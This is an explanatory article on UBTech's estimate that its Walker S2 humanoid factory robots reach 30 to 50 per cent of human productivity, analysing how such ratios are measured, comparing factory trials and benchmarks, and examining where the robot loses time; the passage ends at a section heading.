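# UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid robots at 30–50% of human productivity

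## What UBTech said in January 2026

The Walker S2 is a humanoid robot that the Chinese company UBTech builds for factory work. In January 2026 Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times that Walker S2 robots were 30 to 50 per cent as productive as human workers, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. The Irish Times reprinted the article as *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*. Tam did not specify whether "productive" meant output per hour. If it did, a factory would need two robots to match one worker at the top of the range, or a little over three at the bottom.

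The interview appeared between 21 and 26 January. The reporters described UBTech's agreement with the aircraft maker Airbus as news of that week, and *China's UBTECH expands overseas reach with Airbus robot deal* (Xinhua, 2026) dates the company's announcement to 21 January. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) quoted the interview on 26 January.

The reporters paraphrased the figure and quoted Tam directly only on manufacturers' fear of falling behind Tesla and the value of data from robots already at work. They call the robots "efficient" in the opening line and "productive" in the sentence with the range, while the company's target for 2027 concerns "performance". All three terms probably refer to the same ratio, but nobody in the article defines it. The admission carries some weight because a brand officer has little reason to understate a product.

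UBTech wants the Walker S2 to reach 80 per cent of human performance by 2027. Starting from the 30–50 per cent that Tam gave, the robot's output would have to rise by a factor of between 1.6 and almost 2.7 within two years at most. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told the Financial Times that UBTech's goals were feasible, and that 80 per cent might be enough for a factory because robots take no breaks or holidays. His point about breaks holds only if the percentage compares output per hour worked, because a comparison of whole days would already include them. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis called the company's targets "very ambitious". He added that most humanoid robots in China had gone to government-sponsored research centres, and that such placements prove little about commercial use. Neither analyst offered measurements of the robot at work.

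### UBTech and the Walker line

Zhou Jian, who is still chief executive, founded UBTech in Shenzhen. The company was established in March 2012 and its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 29 December 2023, according to its company profile, *优必选科技简介* (2025). For most of the years between, it earned its money mainly from educational robots rather than factory ones. Shenzhen Government Online describes it as China's biggest manufacturer of educational and humanoid robots. UBTech robots danced on the Spring Festival Gala, China's televised New Year show, in 2016, and later models guided visitors around museums and exhibitions, according to Ma's *Humanoids in factories share knowledge as they learn* (2025). Even in 2024, revenue came mainly from consumer and educational robots, according to the Financial Times article.

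In 2025 UBTech delivered 1,079 full-size humanoid robots and earned 820 million yuan from them, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *UBTECH Robotics leads global market* (2026). That revenue was up more than 2,203 per cent on the previous year, which implies about 36 million yuan in 2024. So when Tam spoke, UBTech had only about a year's experience of selling full-size humanoids in quantity, and much less with the Walker S2.

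The original Walker was a life-size, two-legged robot that UBTech calls the first of its kind in China to reach the market. The industrial versions have an S in their names. UBTech's product page lists the first Walker S as 1.7 metres tall with 41 servo joints, which are motor-driven joints that move to a commanded position and have sensors to measure the force on them. A smaller prototype, the 1.35-metre Walker S Lite, went into a car factory for a trial in July 2024. The 1.72-metre Walker S1 followed that October, with touch sensors in its five-fingered hands.

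UBTech launched the Walker S2 in July 2025 (CnTechPost, *UBTech CEO says robots will first replace hard-to-fill factory jobs*, 2026). The robot stands 1.76 metres tall and weighs 73 kilograms. Ye (2026), in *优必选*, reports that it can lift 15 kilograms anywhere between the floor and a height of 1.8 metres, and that its waist turns 162 degrees to either side. It is best known for changing its own battery, which UBTech says takes no more than three minutes. Volume production and the first large deliveries began in November 2025 (UBTech, 2025), about two months before Tam rated the robots.

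Tam's range does not cover the Walker S2's successor, the Walker S3, which UBTech unveiled on 29 November 2026. The S3 has more onboard computing power and, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026), a longer operating time.

### Humanoid robots and industrial robot arms

The industrial robots that already fill car plants are jointed arms, each fixed at one station. Engineers arrange the station around the arm so that a conveyor or a clamp presents each part in the same place, a cable supplies the power, and the arm repeats a programmed movement. Unlike a Walker, the arm does not have to find the part, walk to it or keep its balance. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes most industrial robots as fixed, single-purpose machines. It reports that Chinese manufacturers made 556,000 industrial robots and 12,800 humanoids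 in 2025, a ratio of about 43 to one. Those 12,800 were about 90 per cent of all the humanoids made in the world.

The argument for a human shape is that the aisles, shelves, workbenches and boxes in an ordinary factory are designed for human bodies. A robot with roughly the same height and reach can in principle take over a job without anyone rebuilding the station. It can also walk to another job when production changes. UBTech sells its robots on these grounds, as machines that cope with "unstructured environments" (places where objects and people are not always in the same position) and can do several kinds of work. Lau also told the Financial Times that humanoids could be useful in factories not designed for automation. Zhou told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that humanoids would first take jobs that factories struggle to fill because conditions are harsh. Those jobs are also laid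 out for people.

Walking also has drawbacks. The analysts in the Financial Times article pointed out that a humanoid has to carry its own power supply, control many more moving joints than a robot arm, and possibly make more complicated decisions. Ngo adds that moving, balancing and handling objects drain the battery, and that two-legged robots move cautiously.

The two tasks Tam named fit poorly with the argument for a human shape, because MERICS lists material handling and inspection among the things fixed industrial robots already do. Where boxes arrive steadily at one spot, the humanoid competes with a robotic arm as well as a worker, so a factory manager needs to know more than its productivity relative to the worker. The humanoid's advantage has to come from places where the work moves around or changes too often to justify a fixed machine. Tam acknowledged that a person had to change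 the Walker robots' hands for different tasks, which limits that advantage. UBTech hoped to solve this during 2026 with a single multifunctional hand.

### Was 30 to 50 per cent an improvement?

UBTech had given a productivity figure for its robots before. In July 2024 the Walker S Lite spent 21 days moving materials at a Ningbo factory owned by Zeekr, an electric-car brand of the carmaker Geely. It worked at 20 per cent of the efficiency of manual labour, according to People's Daily's *人形机器人进厂“打工”记* (2025). The robot moved slowly, and to find a box it had to scan a QR code on the pallet underneath. Jiao Jichao, who heads UBTech's research institute, said the problems to solve were route planning, speed and working long hours in high temperatures.

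At face value, the Walker S2 was 1.5 to 2.5 times as productive, relative to a human worker, as the company's robot of eighteen months earlier. The figures from the intervening months make that harder to trust as a trend.

When the Walker S1 arrived at the same factory, it carried boxes about 25 per cent faster than its predecessor. If nothing else changed, that would raise a ratio of 20 per cent to 25 per cent. But China Daily's *Humanoid robot serves as a quality inspector* (2024) also credits the Walker S1 with "nearly doubling its work efficiency", which would raise the ratio to almost 40 per cent. Both claims can be true if the robot saved time elsewhere, for instance by no longer stopping to scan codes, or if "efficiency" included the new inspection work, where UBTech halved the time per check and reported an accuracy above 99 per cent. Nobody explained which was the case. If 40 per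 cent is right, the Walker S1 had already reached the middle of the range that Tam later gave for the Walker S2.

A second doubling dates from early 2025. Lu reports in *UBTECH's Walker S1 Robot prepares for mass rollout in Q2* that the Walker S1 achieved a twofold increase in efficiency and a 30 per cent gain in stability after its first phase of training at the carmaker BYD. The efficiency figure has no human baseline. It probably means the robot had become twice as efficient as when it started at BYD, but since UBTech published no starting point, the result could lie almost anywhere below a worker's output.

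In August 2025, a month after the Walker S2's launch, Jiao spoke about its improvements at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. *Humanoid Robots Will Evolve from 'Individual Intelligence' to 'Collective Intelligence'* (Zhang, 2025) describes one of them as "faster gait speeds matching human efficiency at 50% capacity". The wording is unclear and may mean either that the robot walks at half a person's pace or that it does half a person's work. If it means the second, UBTech claimed 50 per cent in August and a more modest 30 to 50 per cent in January, perhaps because it had delivered hundreds of robots to customers by then.

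The Walker S2 very probably outperforms the Walker S Lite, since it is a full-sized machine with better hands and the 20 per cent figure came from a first attempt. We can't tell from these figures how much better it is, because the 20 per cent came from one job at one factory, while Tam's range covers at least two kinds of job at places he did not name. It is even less certain that the Walker S2 outperforms the Walker S1 at all.

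### What the figure leaves out

Tam gave one range for at least two very different activities, including stacking and inspection. The robot might reach 30 per cent on one and 50 per cent on the other, or the range might reflect differences between factories or between days at the same factory. UBTech did not name a site, describe a repeatable test, or say how many robots it had observed or for how long. It also did not say which workers' output counted as 100 per cent, although the robot would score differently against an experienced worker than against a new recruit.

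Tam's range applies only to "certain tasks", the ones the robot can do. A person on a production line also clears jams, fetches missing parts and notices when something looks wrong. The robot produces nothing on a task it cannot do, so its average over everything in a worker's day would be below 30 to 50 per cent, possibly far below.

Most of these limits were lost as other publications repeated the estimate. The Financial Times opened with the upper end of the range, accurately describing the machines as "at most half as efficient" as people. MERICS's *UBTech*, a short company profile, kept that wording. The headlines of both The Irish Times and Ngo's article changed "at most half" to "only half", which presents the top of the range as the result, and replaced the Walker S2 with "robots" in one and "humanoid robots" in the other. Ngo's first sentence restores the limits, but a reader who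 saw only the headline would take one company's estimate of one model for a finding about the whole industry. The main text of the longer MERICS report on Chinese robotics also applies "only half as efficient as humans" to humanoids in Chinese factories generally, and it credits the remark to UBTech's founder, who is Zhou, not Tam.

Other writers reported speed, though Tam had spoken of productivity. Jacobs gave the range correctly in the article but put speed in the title, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, and Gadget Review did the same in *Chinese Factories Rush to Deploy Half-Speed Robot Workers To Do Human Jobs*. Speed and productivity can differ. A robot that handled boxes at half a worker's pace but dropped or misplaced one in five would have 50 per cent of the worker's speed and 40 per cent of the worker's good output.

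## How a robot's output is compared with a worker's

A robot's output depends not only on its speed but also on how often it drops boxes, breaks down, and waits for people to help it. A worker's output also depends on the time spent on breaks. Production engineers use a few standard quantities to calculate output from speed.

Cycle time is the time needed for one repetition of a task, such as picking up a box, placing it on a pallet and returning for the next. Takt time is the time a production line allows each station for one unit. A line that must produce 60 units an hour has a takt time of 60 seconds, regardless of how fast its workers and machines are. Throughput is the number of units completed per hour.

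Availability is the share of scheduled time when a machine can work, so charging and repairs reduce it. Success rate is the share of attempts the robot completes correctly without human help. An intervention is any time a person must reset or correct the robot, or take over from it.

### The productivity ratio

The productivity ratio is the robot's good units per scheduled hour divided by the worker's. For the robot, good units per hour are

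$$\frac{3600 \times A \times s}{c + (1 - s) \times f}$$

where $A$ is availability, $s$ is the success rate, $c$ is the cycle time in seconds and $f$ is the number of seconds lost to each failure. The bottom of the fraction is the average time per attempt once failures are spread over all the attempts. Time lost to failures must not also count against availability, or it enters the sum twice. For the worker it is enough to divide the seconds worked in the hour by the cycle time, as long as that cycle time includes correcting mistakes.

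The following example is invented. A worker stacks a box every 30 seconds and works 50 minutes of each hour, which comes to 100 boxes an hour. A robot takes 60 seconds per box, is available 90 per cent of the time and succeeds on 95 per cent of attempts. Each failure adds three minutes. An attempt therefore takes 69 seconds on average, so the robot makes about 47 attempts in its 54 available minutes and stacks about 45 boxes correctly.

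A company could truthfully quote any of three figures for this robot. It reaches 50 per cent of the worker's level on speed alone, 45 per cent per scheduled hour, and 37 per cent against a worker who takes no breaks and so stacks 120 boxes.

The robot can improve by failing less often as well as by moving faster. With a success rate of 99 per cent, it would stack about 52 boxes an hour, the same as if it cut ten seconds from its cycle time without changing its success rate.

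The ratio also leaves out the time workers spend dealing with failures, so it can considerably overstate a robot's contribution. The robot in the example fails between two and three times an hour. If a worker has to spend the full three minutes on each failure, that takes seven minutes an hour, enough time to stack 14 boxes. The robot's net contribution is then about 30 boxes rather than 45.

The period chosen for the comparison can affect the result even more than breaks do. Voigt and Haddadin (2026), in *Models Matter*, tested a robot arm on four jobs from industrial companies, including the assembly of control cabinets. One arm worked at 25 to 33 per cent of human speed. The paper's abstract gives 150 to 200 per cent of a worker's daily output, but this is a projection for two arms running 24 hours a day, compared with one person on an eight-hour shift. Doubling the arms and tripling the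 hours multiplies the original ratio by six. If Tam's 30 to 50 per cent also compared a robot's 24-hour day with a worker's eight-hour shift, a single Walker S2 would produce only 10 to 17 per cent as much per hour as a worker. The published wording allows that reading, though it is unlikely.

The worker's speed in the ratio can come from standard times or from timing the people who do the job. Voigt and Haddadin used Methods-Time Measurement, which breaks a job into basic hand movements and gives each a standard time, and found that the results agreed with observed human times. Timing workers gives a more realistic figure for one factory, but the figure depends on who is working there, and people disagree even about how fast a human parcel sorter is.

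### A Korean factory trial

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, timed a robot and the workers who did the same job. The researchers all work for Neuromeka, the South Korean company that makes the robot, and the trial took place in its factory. The robot has two arms fixed at a workstation, one with a two-fingered gripper and the other with a soldering iron, and is not a humanoid. It picks up the core of an electric motor, pushes three flexible power cables into holes with less than a millimetre of clearance, and solders them in place. Workers had always done this by hand because the cables bend and the position of the holes varies.

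Three experienced workers, timed 37 times in all, took an average of 141 seconds per motor. The robot took 159 seconds, or 89 per cent of the workers' speed. Its times also varied less. Some human cycles took more than three minutes because the worker was tired or had to correct a mistake.

The robot produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, an average of 172 seconds per motor. The average is 159 seconds when the time the robot spent slowed or stopped for people is excluded. Workers came to the station every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and remove finished motors. A laser scanner monitored the space in place of a fence. The robot slowed to 70 per cent of its normal speed when someone came close to the table, and stopped when anyone entered its working area.

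Kim and colleagues replayed sensor recordings from the production of ten motors to estimate how much time these pauses add. Their system lengthened production by about 9 per cent. A more conventional rule, which stops the robot whenever anything comes within 20 centimetres of the table, would have lengthened it by 23 per cent. The system is a research prototype with no safety certificate, so a factory that installed such a robot now might face a delay closer to 23 per cent.

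The comparison changes again when workers take breaks. The researchers assumed that people work for 50 minutes and then rest for ten, to reflect Korean legal requirements. In 50 minutes, a worker finishes about 21 motors and the robot about 19. The robot keeps working during the break and ends the hour with between 22 and 23, which is why the researchers put the point where the slower robot overtakes the worker at about an hour. Based on the average times, the worker regains the lead for part of the second hour, and the robot stays ahead from the second break onward.

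That projection assumes that nobody comes near the robot. The robot actually averaged 172 seconds per motor, or 20.9 motors an hour compared with the worker's 21.3, and at that rate it never catches up. The ratios in the table, calculated from the study's timings, show how much the result depends on what is counted.

| Basis of comparison | Robot | Worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per motor, nobody near the robot | 159 s | 141 s | 89% |
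| Time per motor, with pauses for people | 172 s | 141 s | 82% |
| Motors per hour with worker's breaks, nobody near the robot | 22.6 | 21.3 | 106% |
| Motors per hour with worker's breaks and pauses for people | 20.9 | 21.3 | 98% |
| The same, with the conventional stopping rule | 18.4 | 21.3 | 87% |

These figures exclude three stoppages, which the researchers left out of the 5 hours and 10 minutes. The solder feeder jammed once, and the operator twice forgot to load cables. Recovery times in the study were about five minutes for the feeder and 16 seconds for each missing cable, so including the stoppages would lower the 98 per cent by only about two points.

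Failures had a similarly small effect. The robot attached 322 of 324 cables correctly, a success rate of 99.4 per cent. Both failures involved the black cable, and each motor has only one, so two of the 108 motors were faulty and the success rate per motor was 98 per cent. A product that needs many operations can have a noticeably lower success rate than any one of them. A worker repaired each faulty motor in about 47 seconds.

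The Walker S2 would probably do worse than the Korean robot on most of these measures, because it has to walk and balance, while the Korean robot had a station built around it. The study is more useful as an example of what a company can disclose, since readers can recalculate its ratio with different assumptions, which they can't do with Tam's ratio.

### Why an hourly ratio misleads on a paced line

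An hourly ratio suits work that can wait, such as clearing a stack of boxes by the end of a shift. But many factory jobs are on paced lines, where each station has to finish its unit within a fixed time, called the takt time, because the next station needs it.

Suppose the boxes in the invented example come off a line with a takt time of 30 seconds. The worker keeps up. The robot needs 60 seconds even when nothing goes wrong, so either it misses at least half the boxes or the whole line slows down to match it. If the line slows down, replacing one worker cuts every station's output from 100 units an hour to 45 at most and leaves the people at the other stations idle more than half the time.

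The robot may also lose the benefit of working through breaks. If everyone earlier on the line stops for ten minutes, no boxes arrive and the robot has to wait. It then stacks about 37 boxes an hour to the worker's 100, so the lowest of the three ratios is the right one for this line. The factory would need three robots in parallel, although the 50 per cent speed figure suggests two. It would also have to find floor space for them and a way to share out the boxes. A buffer, a small stock of parts between stations, can cover a three-minute failure but can't make up for a robot that is always too slow, because the stock eventually runs out.

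The Korean robot had a buffer of this kind. Workers loaded enough parts for 12 to 15 minutes, so the robot could keep working through a ten-minute break.

It also shows how a slower robot can still help if the factory rearranges the work around it. One worker had previously run a circuit-board dipping machine, soldered the motor cables and tested the finished motors, which took 319 seconds per motor. That worker could do the other two jobs while the robot soldered. Kim and colleagues calculate that this would cut the time to between 160 and 176 seconds per motor, increasing throughput by 81 to 99 per cent.

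They estimate an increase of only about 5 per cent for the whole factory. They subtracted the time saved from the 3,197 seconds that all the production steps take together, as if the factory finished one motor before starting the next. When stations work at the same time, the slowest one limits the factory's output. The gain could be far more than 5 per cent if this stage was the slowest, or zero if another was.

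Moving conveyors make timing stricter still, because a robot cannot go back for a part it misses. In Sung, Duan and colleagues' *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark for robots on production lines, the time between parts is the distance between them divided by the belt's speed. The researchers trained a robot arm to move parts from a belt to a tray, using a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements). The arm placed 25 of 72 parts when the belt moved at 3 centimetres per second, and 17 of 72 at 5 centimetres per second.

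If the parts were the same distance apart at both speeds, the faster belt delivered two-thirds more per hour, and the arm placed about 13 per cent more while missing almost twice as many. A gain this small could be chance in a trial of this size, but it shows how a robot's hourly output can rise while the robot becomes less useful to the next station.

Sung and colleagues also tested the same type of model in simulation, adding the conditions of a production line one at a time. Its success rate fell from 97 per cent to 44 per cent, and then almost to zero once it had to handle several parts in a row. This suggests that a success rate from a single, stationary task is a poor predictor of performance on a line, although the test does not isolate the effect of each condition because the conditions accumulated.

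### Standards for humanoid performance

Buyers still have no established test for checking a claim like Tam's. In April 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a common set of walking and handling tasks for humanoids, described in its *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International welcomed the proposal and wrote that there was "no agreed-upon way to measure what any of them can actually do", according to The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026).

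The NIST tasks are the minimum a commercial humanoid should be able to do, and the proposal does not compare robots with workers. Manufacturers may run the tests themselves, and NIST plans to publish combined results to show the state of the art, so a factory manager choosing between two models might learn little about either.

China's YD/T 6770-2026, a standard for "embodied AI" (AI that controls a physical body such as a robot), took effect on 1 June 2026. People's Daily reports that it sets rules for the test environment, the choice of tasks, the test procedure and the calculation of results. The tests may run in simulation, a real environment or a combination of the two, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026). The drafters built a library of more than 10,000 test tasks, which China Central Television says covers industry, homes,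 shops and logistics. These accounts describe a test of what a system can do and mention no comparison with human output.

The most specific requirements come from a Chinese deployment programme. Huanqiu's *开启中国机器人的“作业模式”* (2026) reports that the industry ministry and the commission that oversees state-owned companies set out in 2026 to have humanoids working regularly at selected sites by the end of the year. Applicants must fill in a government planning template with measurable targets for qualities such as precision, efficiency and reliability. The sample entry is for a robot that plugs high-voltage test connectors into battery packs. The robot must recognise the parts with at least 98 per cent accuracy, succeed on at least 99 per cent of attempts, and take no more than 15 seconds each time to fit the line's takt time.

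Those targets are sensible, and the time limit directly addresses pacing. But a robot that makes an attempt every 15 seconds and succeeds 99 per cent of the time still fails about once every 25 minutes. The sample does not limit how long a failure may hold up the line or how often a person may intervene. It also omits how long a worker takes to do the same job, so a robot could meet every target and its productivity ratio would still be unknown.

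Other projects address different questions or are unfinished. Fraunhofer IPA (2026), a German research institute, offers independent tests of industrial humanoids for qualities such as energy efficiency, data security and suitability for cleanrooms. In July China's industry ministry consulted on technical requirements for humanoids in home appliance factories and electrical substations, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has a draft framework for assessing embodied AI, listed in its *Proposed updates for Consent* (2026).

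The research benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) comes closest to measuring the robot's output in this comparison. It runs robots in a simulated factory and reports completed jobs, jobs per hour, the time and energy each job takes, and the number of failed or unfinished jobs. A real factory could record the same data for a Walker S2, but it would also have to log every intervention and measure a worker's output at the same station.

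## How the Walker S2 does a job and where it loses time

UBTech's product pages give the Walker S2's lifting capacity and reach but almost no timings. The only limitation Michael Tam named when he rated the robot in January 2026 was that a person has to change its hands between tasks. Any fuller explanation of the 30 to 50 per cent figure has to come from the robot's design and from tests of other robots, so most of it is inference.

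### The body and the software

A UBTech brochure on the website of the reseller Funduinoshop lists the robot's weight as 70 kilograms, three less than the Chinese press reports. The lower figure fits better with the Walker S3's weight, which 快科技's *优必选发布全新一代人形机器人Walker S3* (2026) gives as 59.3 kilograms after a 14.29 per cent reduction, implying an earlier weight of about 69 kilograms.

The brochure lists 52 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. If its figure of 11 for the hands means 11 each, the rest of the body has 30. One hand can hold 7.5 kilograms, or 1 kilogram when gripping with the fingers alone. A box at the robot's 15-kilogram payload limit therefore takes both hands at full capacity.

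ITBear's *柳州优必选超级智慧工厂投产，Walker S2工业人形机器人开启智造新篇* (2026) reports that the hand is precise to less than a millimetre and has lasted more than 80,000 cycles in testing. At one grasp a minute, a robot working around the clock would reach 80,000 cycles in 56 days. If the hand failed soon afterwards, that would be a short life for factory equipment, but the test result is only a minimum.

UBTech's *About Us* describes several layers of software. Thinker is a large model that interprets scenes and plans tasks. Thinker-VLA, a vision-language-action model, produces the movements. BrainNet 2.0 and Co-Agent divide the work among several robots and let them share information. Below these, motion-control software keeps the robot upright and drives the joints.

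Another model, Thinker-WM, predicts how objects will move and the results of an action. UBTech released it in May 2026, according to CnTechPost's *UBTech releases world model Thinker-WM to help robots understand physical rules* (2026), so it probably did not contribute to the performance Tam described in January.

### Moving one box

The work starts with an order from the factory. UBTech's Jiao Jichao told Yicai in August 2026 that the company has to connect its robots to the customer's production management system, and that industrial jobs need several robots working together, often with automated vehicles. BrainNet 2.0 and Co-Agent split the order into tasks and assign them. This probably adds little time per box, because one order can cover a whole pallet, but a robot that depends on a vehicle has to wait when the vehicle is late.

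The robot then walks to the shelf or pallet. According to Shenzhen Government Online, its predecessor at the Zeekr factory, the Walker S Lite, used visual mapping, in which software builds a map from camera images and locates the robot on it. UBTech now says its navigation uses vision alone.

The brochure gives a walking speed of 2 metres per second. People usually walk at about 1.4, so top speed can't be what holds the robot back. But it almost certainly walks much more slowly when it carries a box along a crowded aisle and has to turn at each end. Jiao's unclear remark about gait in August 2025 may have meant that the robot walked at half a person's pace. If so, walking ten metres each way would take a worker about 14 seconds and the robot about 29. The difference would account for about half of the 30 extra seconds per box in the earlier invented example, where the robot took 60 seconds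 and the worker 30.

To locate the box, the Walker S2 uses two colour cameras in its head. The box appears in a slightly different position in each image, and this shift shrinks as the distance grows. The distance is

$$Z = \frac{f \times B}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the cameras and $d$ is the shift in pixels. UBTech uses a neural network to estimate the distance of every point in the left-hand image.

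Small errors in the shift matter more at long range because the resulting error in distance grows with the square of the distance. If the cameras are 6 centimetres apart, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the shift is wrong by half a pixel, the estimated distance is wrong by about 8 millimetres at one metre and 75 millimetres at three. Although these camera values are assumptions, with any similar pair the robot can find a pallet from across the aisle but has to move closer and measure again before it reaches for a box.

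UBTech calls the system passive, meaning that it projects no light and depends on visible detail, which blank cardboard has little of. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that reflections and dust can also disrupt robots' perception in factories. When the first measurement is poor, the robot has to take another or risk a bad grasp.

Next the software has to choose where to place the hands and how to move them there without hitting the neighbouring boxes. Xinhua describes walking, visual navigation and route planning as increasingly mature, and says the harder problem is grasping, turning, sorting and assembling objects repeatedly and precisely. Boxes are among the easier objects to handle because they are rigid and have flat sides. The robot still has to determine how firmly to press, and it may have no information about a box's weight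 until it lifts it.

UBTech publishes only one handling time, and it is for a different job, collecting the parts for a vehicle. UBTech says that the Walker S, an earlier model, can pick up two types of component and put them in their places within ten seconds. If that means one of each, the robot takes up to five seconds per part. A person might take two or three seconds for a small part within reach, though this is a rough guess. If so, the robot works at 40 to 60 per cent of human speed even without walking, so slow walking may be only part of the problem.

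The robot lifts with its whole body, because it has to squat or bend at the waist to reach a low box. Other robots struggle with loads near the Walker S2's 15-kilogram maximum. *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026) describes how the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, can move a box just within that limit without lifting it. The G1 presses its hands against the sides and rocks the box forward from corner to corner, because lifting it would put 7.45 kilograms on each arm.

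Carrying a box in front of the body also makes a robot harder to stop. If it stands with its feet flat, the hardest it can brake without taking a step is roughly

$$a = \frac{g \times x}{h}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $x$ is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the toes and $h$ is the height of the centre of mass. With $x$ at 12 centimetres and $h$ at one metre, the limit is about 1.2 metres per second squared. A 15-kilogram box held 40 centimetres in front of a 70-kilogram robot moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 7 centimetres. That leaves only 5 centimetres to the toes and cuts the limit to about 0.5, so the robot needs 2.4 times as long to stop.

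The robot can compensate by leaning back, taking another step or moving more slowly from the start. People have the same problem, but they usually hold a heavy box against the body and recover quickly from a stumble. The numbers here are illustrative, and UBTech may well have better ways to compensate. Still, some loss of speed under load is hard to avoid.

*Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) shows how many separate movements the job involves. In a full-size copy of a factory area, a humanoid took a box from a stacked pallet, walked with a 5-kilogram load, put the box down and walked to the next task. In another test, it squatted to the height of a rack, stayed crouched while it placed the box, and stood up. A worker tends to combine these movements, turning while lifting and stepping away as they put the box down. A robot that has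 to settle its balance after each movement loses a second or two every time.

After placing the box, the robot has to confirm that it is in the right position and has not slipped. Cameras can check the position, and touch sensors can detect whether the box has left the robot's hands. If something has gone wrong, Co-Agent is supposed to respond. UBTech's Zhou Jian told Science and Technology Daily that Co-Agent lets the robot understand, plan and execute tasks and handle exceptions in a closed loop. Zhou did not say which exceptions the robot can handle by itself or how long it takes to handle them.

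### Inspecting a part

Quality inspection involves no load, so it avoids most of the delays caused by lifting and balancing. The robot receives a list of points to check. At each point, it positions its cameras, takes images, compares them with what should be there and records the result. At the carmaker NIO, a Walker S robot checked door locks on the production line. Science and Technology Daily says it did so with millimetre precision.

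The Walker S2's cameras are in its head, so it may have to bend, turn or step sideways to see from another angle, while a worker can glance at a lock and feel whether it closes. To get a sharp image of a moving car, the robot may also have to hold still as the car passes or track it.

On a moving line, however, a robot that completed every check in the time allowed would do as much work as the person it replaced. If the 30 to 50 per cent figure applies to such a line, the robot probably makes fewer checks per car. For example, a worker might check ten points in a minute and the robot four, so someone else would have to check the other six.

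UBTech claims an inspection accuracy above 99 per cent, but the benefit depends on how common faults are. Suppose ten parts in 1,000 are faulty and the robot judges 99 per cent of both good and faulty parts correctly. It finds nearly all the faulty parts but also rejects about ten good ones, so about half of its alarms are false. Someone has to check all of the roughly 20 rejected parts, and the robot's inspection speed does not include that person's time.

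### How fast the models run

A vision-language-action model repeatedly takes the latest camera images and the instruction, computes a short sequence of movements, and sends it to the controller. The controller runs much faster than the model because a robot can lose its balance in a fraction of a second. The survey *Embodied Intelligence for Flexible Manufacturing* (2026) describes one whole-body controller that updates 100 times a second and another that reaches 2,000.

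*TurboVLA* (2026) presents a model built for speed. It runs 32 times a second on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. In one set of simulated tests, it planned 50 movements at a time.

The time lost to slow computation depends on whether the robot stops to wait for it. Suppose a robot carries out 30 movements a second, so a sequence of 50 takes 1.7 seconds. If it pauses after every sequence, a model that takes 31 milliseconds to compute the next one adds about 2 per cent to the time, and a model that takes half a second adds 30 per cent.

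The robot can avoid the pause by computing the next sequence during the current one, but then it plans from outdated images. This matters much more beside a conveyor, where objects keep moving, than beside a stationary pallet. Shorter sequences let the robot use newer images but make it pause more often. With ten movements per sequence, a robot running the half-second model would spend more time waiting than moving.

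UBTech told Yicai in August 2026 that the "inference efficiency" of Thinker-VLA in industrial work had risen by 176 per cent. If that means runs per second, each run takes 36 per cent of the time it used to. A half-second delay, for example, would fall to 0.18 seconds, but UBTech didn't give the original run time, so the actual saving is unknown. The company presented the change mainly as a way to cut costs, because the robot's graphics chip now needs 32 gigabytes of memory rather than 64. The claim suggests that computation was slower when Tam gave his figure seven months earlier.

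UBTech's research on Thinker does not settle the matter either. In *Thinker*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how well the model understands scenes and plans tasks. They trained it partly on first-person videos, because models trained on ordinary images often confuse the robot's viewpoint with an onlooker's. They also supplied the last frame of each video separately, because it shows the current state of the robot's job and such models tend to overlook the end of a video.

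The version with seven billion parameters averaged 63.5 on RoboVQA, a question-answering test about robot tasks. The score measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer, so it is only indirect evidence of a good plan. On EgoPlan-Bench2, which tests the choice of the next action in everyday situations, the model was right 58.2 per cent of the time overall and 55 per cent in work scenes. A rival model with 32 billion parameters scored 57.2 per cent overall. A smaller model with similar results is useful in a robot, where computing power is limited.

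Pan and colleagues also trained Thinker on 200,000 examples of industrial planning, but they report no results from a factory task and did not measure the robot's speed or its success at grasping. UBTech has since released a smaller version built on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. In the *Thinker* model card, which describes this version, UBTech claims records on seven benchmarks in planning, spatial understanding and locating objects in images.

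A robot running a fast model can still lose time on failed attempts. TurboVLA succeeded in 97.6 per cent of 2,000 attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated handling tasks, but in only 72 per cent of attempts to put a can in a basket in another simulation. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested several models on a small physical arm, with 20 attempts per task. Their success rates were 70 to 95 per cent for moving a pen, but at most 10 per cent for sorting objects by colour. The failures included unstable grasps, poor alignment and loops in which the arm repeated a movement.

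A repetition loop is a particular problem in a factory because the robot appears to be working, so a supervisor may not notice for a while that no boxes are arriving. The small arm is very different from a Walker S2 trained for one job, so its success rates are a poor guide to UBTech's. The two robots are more likely to share kinds of failure than success rates.

### Changing hands

Having to change the robot's hands manually is the clearest limitation because Tam described it himself, but it probably explains little of why the robot is only 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human. Tam gave that range for particular tasks, and a robot that stacks boxes all day doesn't need to change hands. A hand chosen for one task should, if anything, make the robot faster at it.

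The robot loses time to hand changes when a factory wants it to do several jobs. If each change takes ten minutes, including the wait for a technician, two changes take up about 4 per cent of an eight-hour shift. The ten minutes is a guess, because Tam gave no duration. Load limits may explain why one hand doesn't yet suit every job, since fingers that can hold only one kilogram are better for small parts than for a full crate. UBTech has given the Walker S3 quick-release hands, which should make changes faster.

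### Changing batteries

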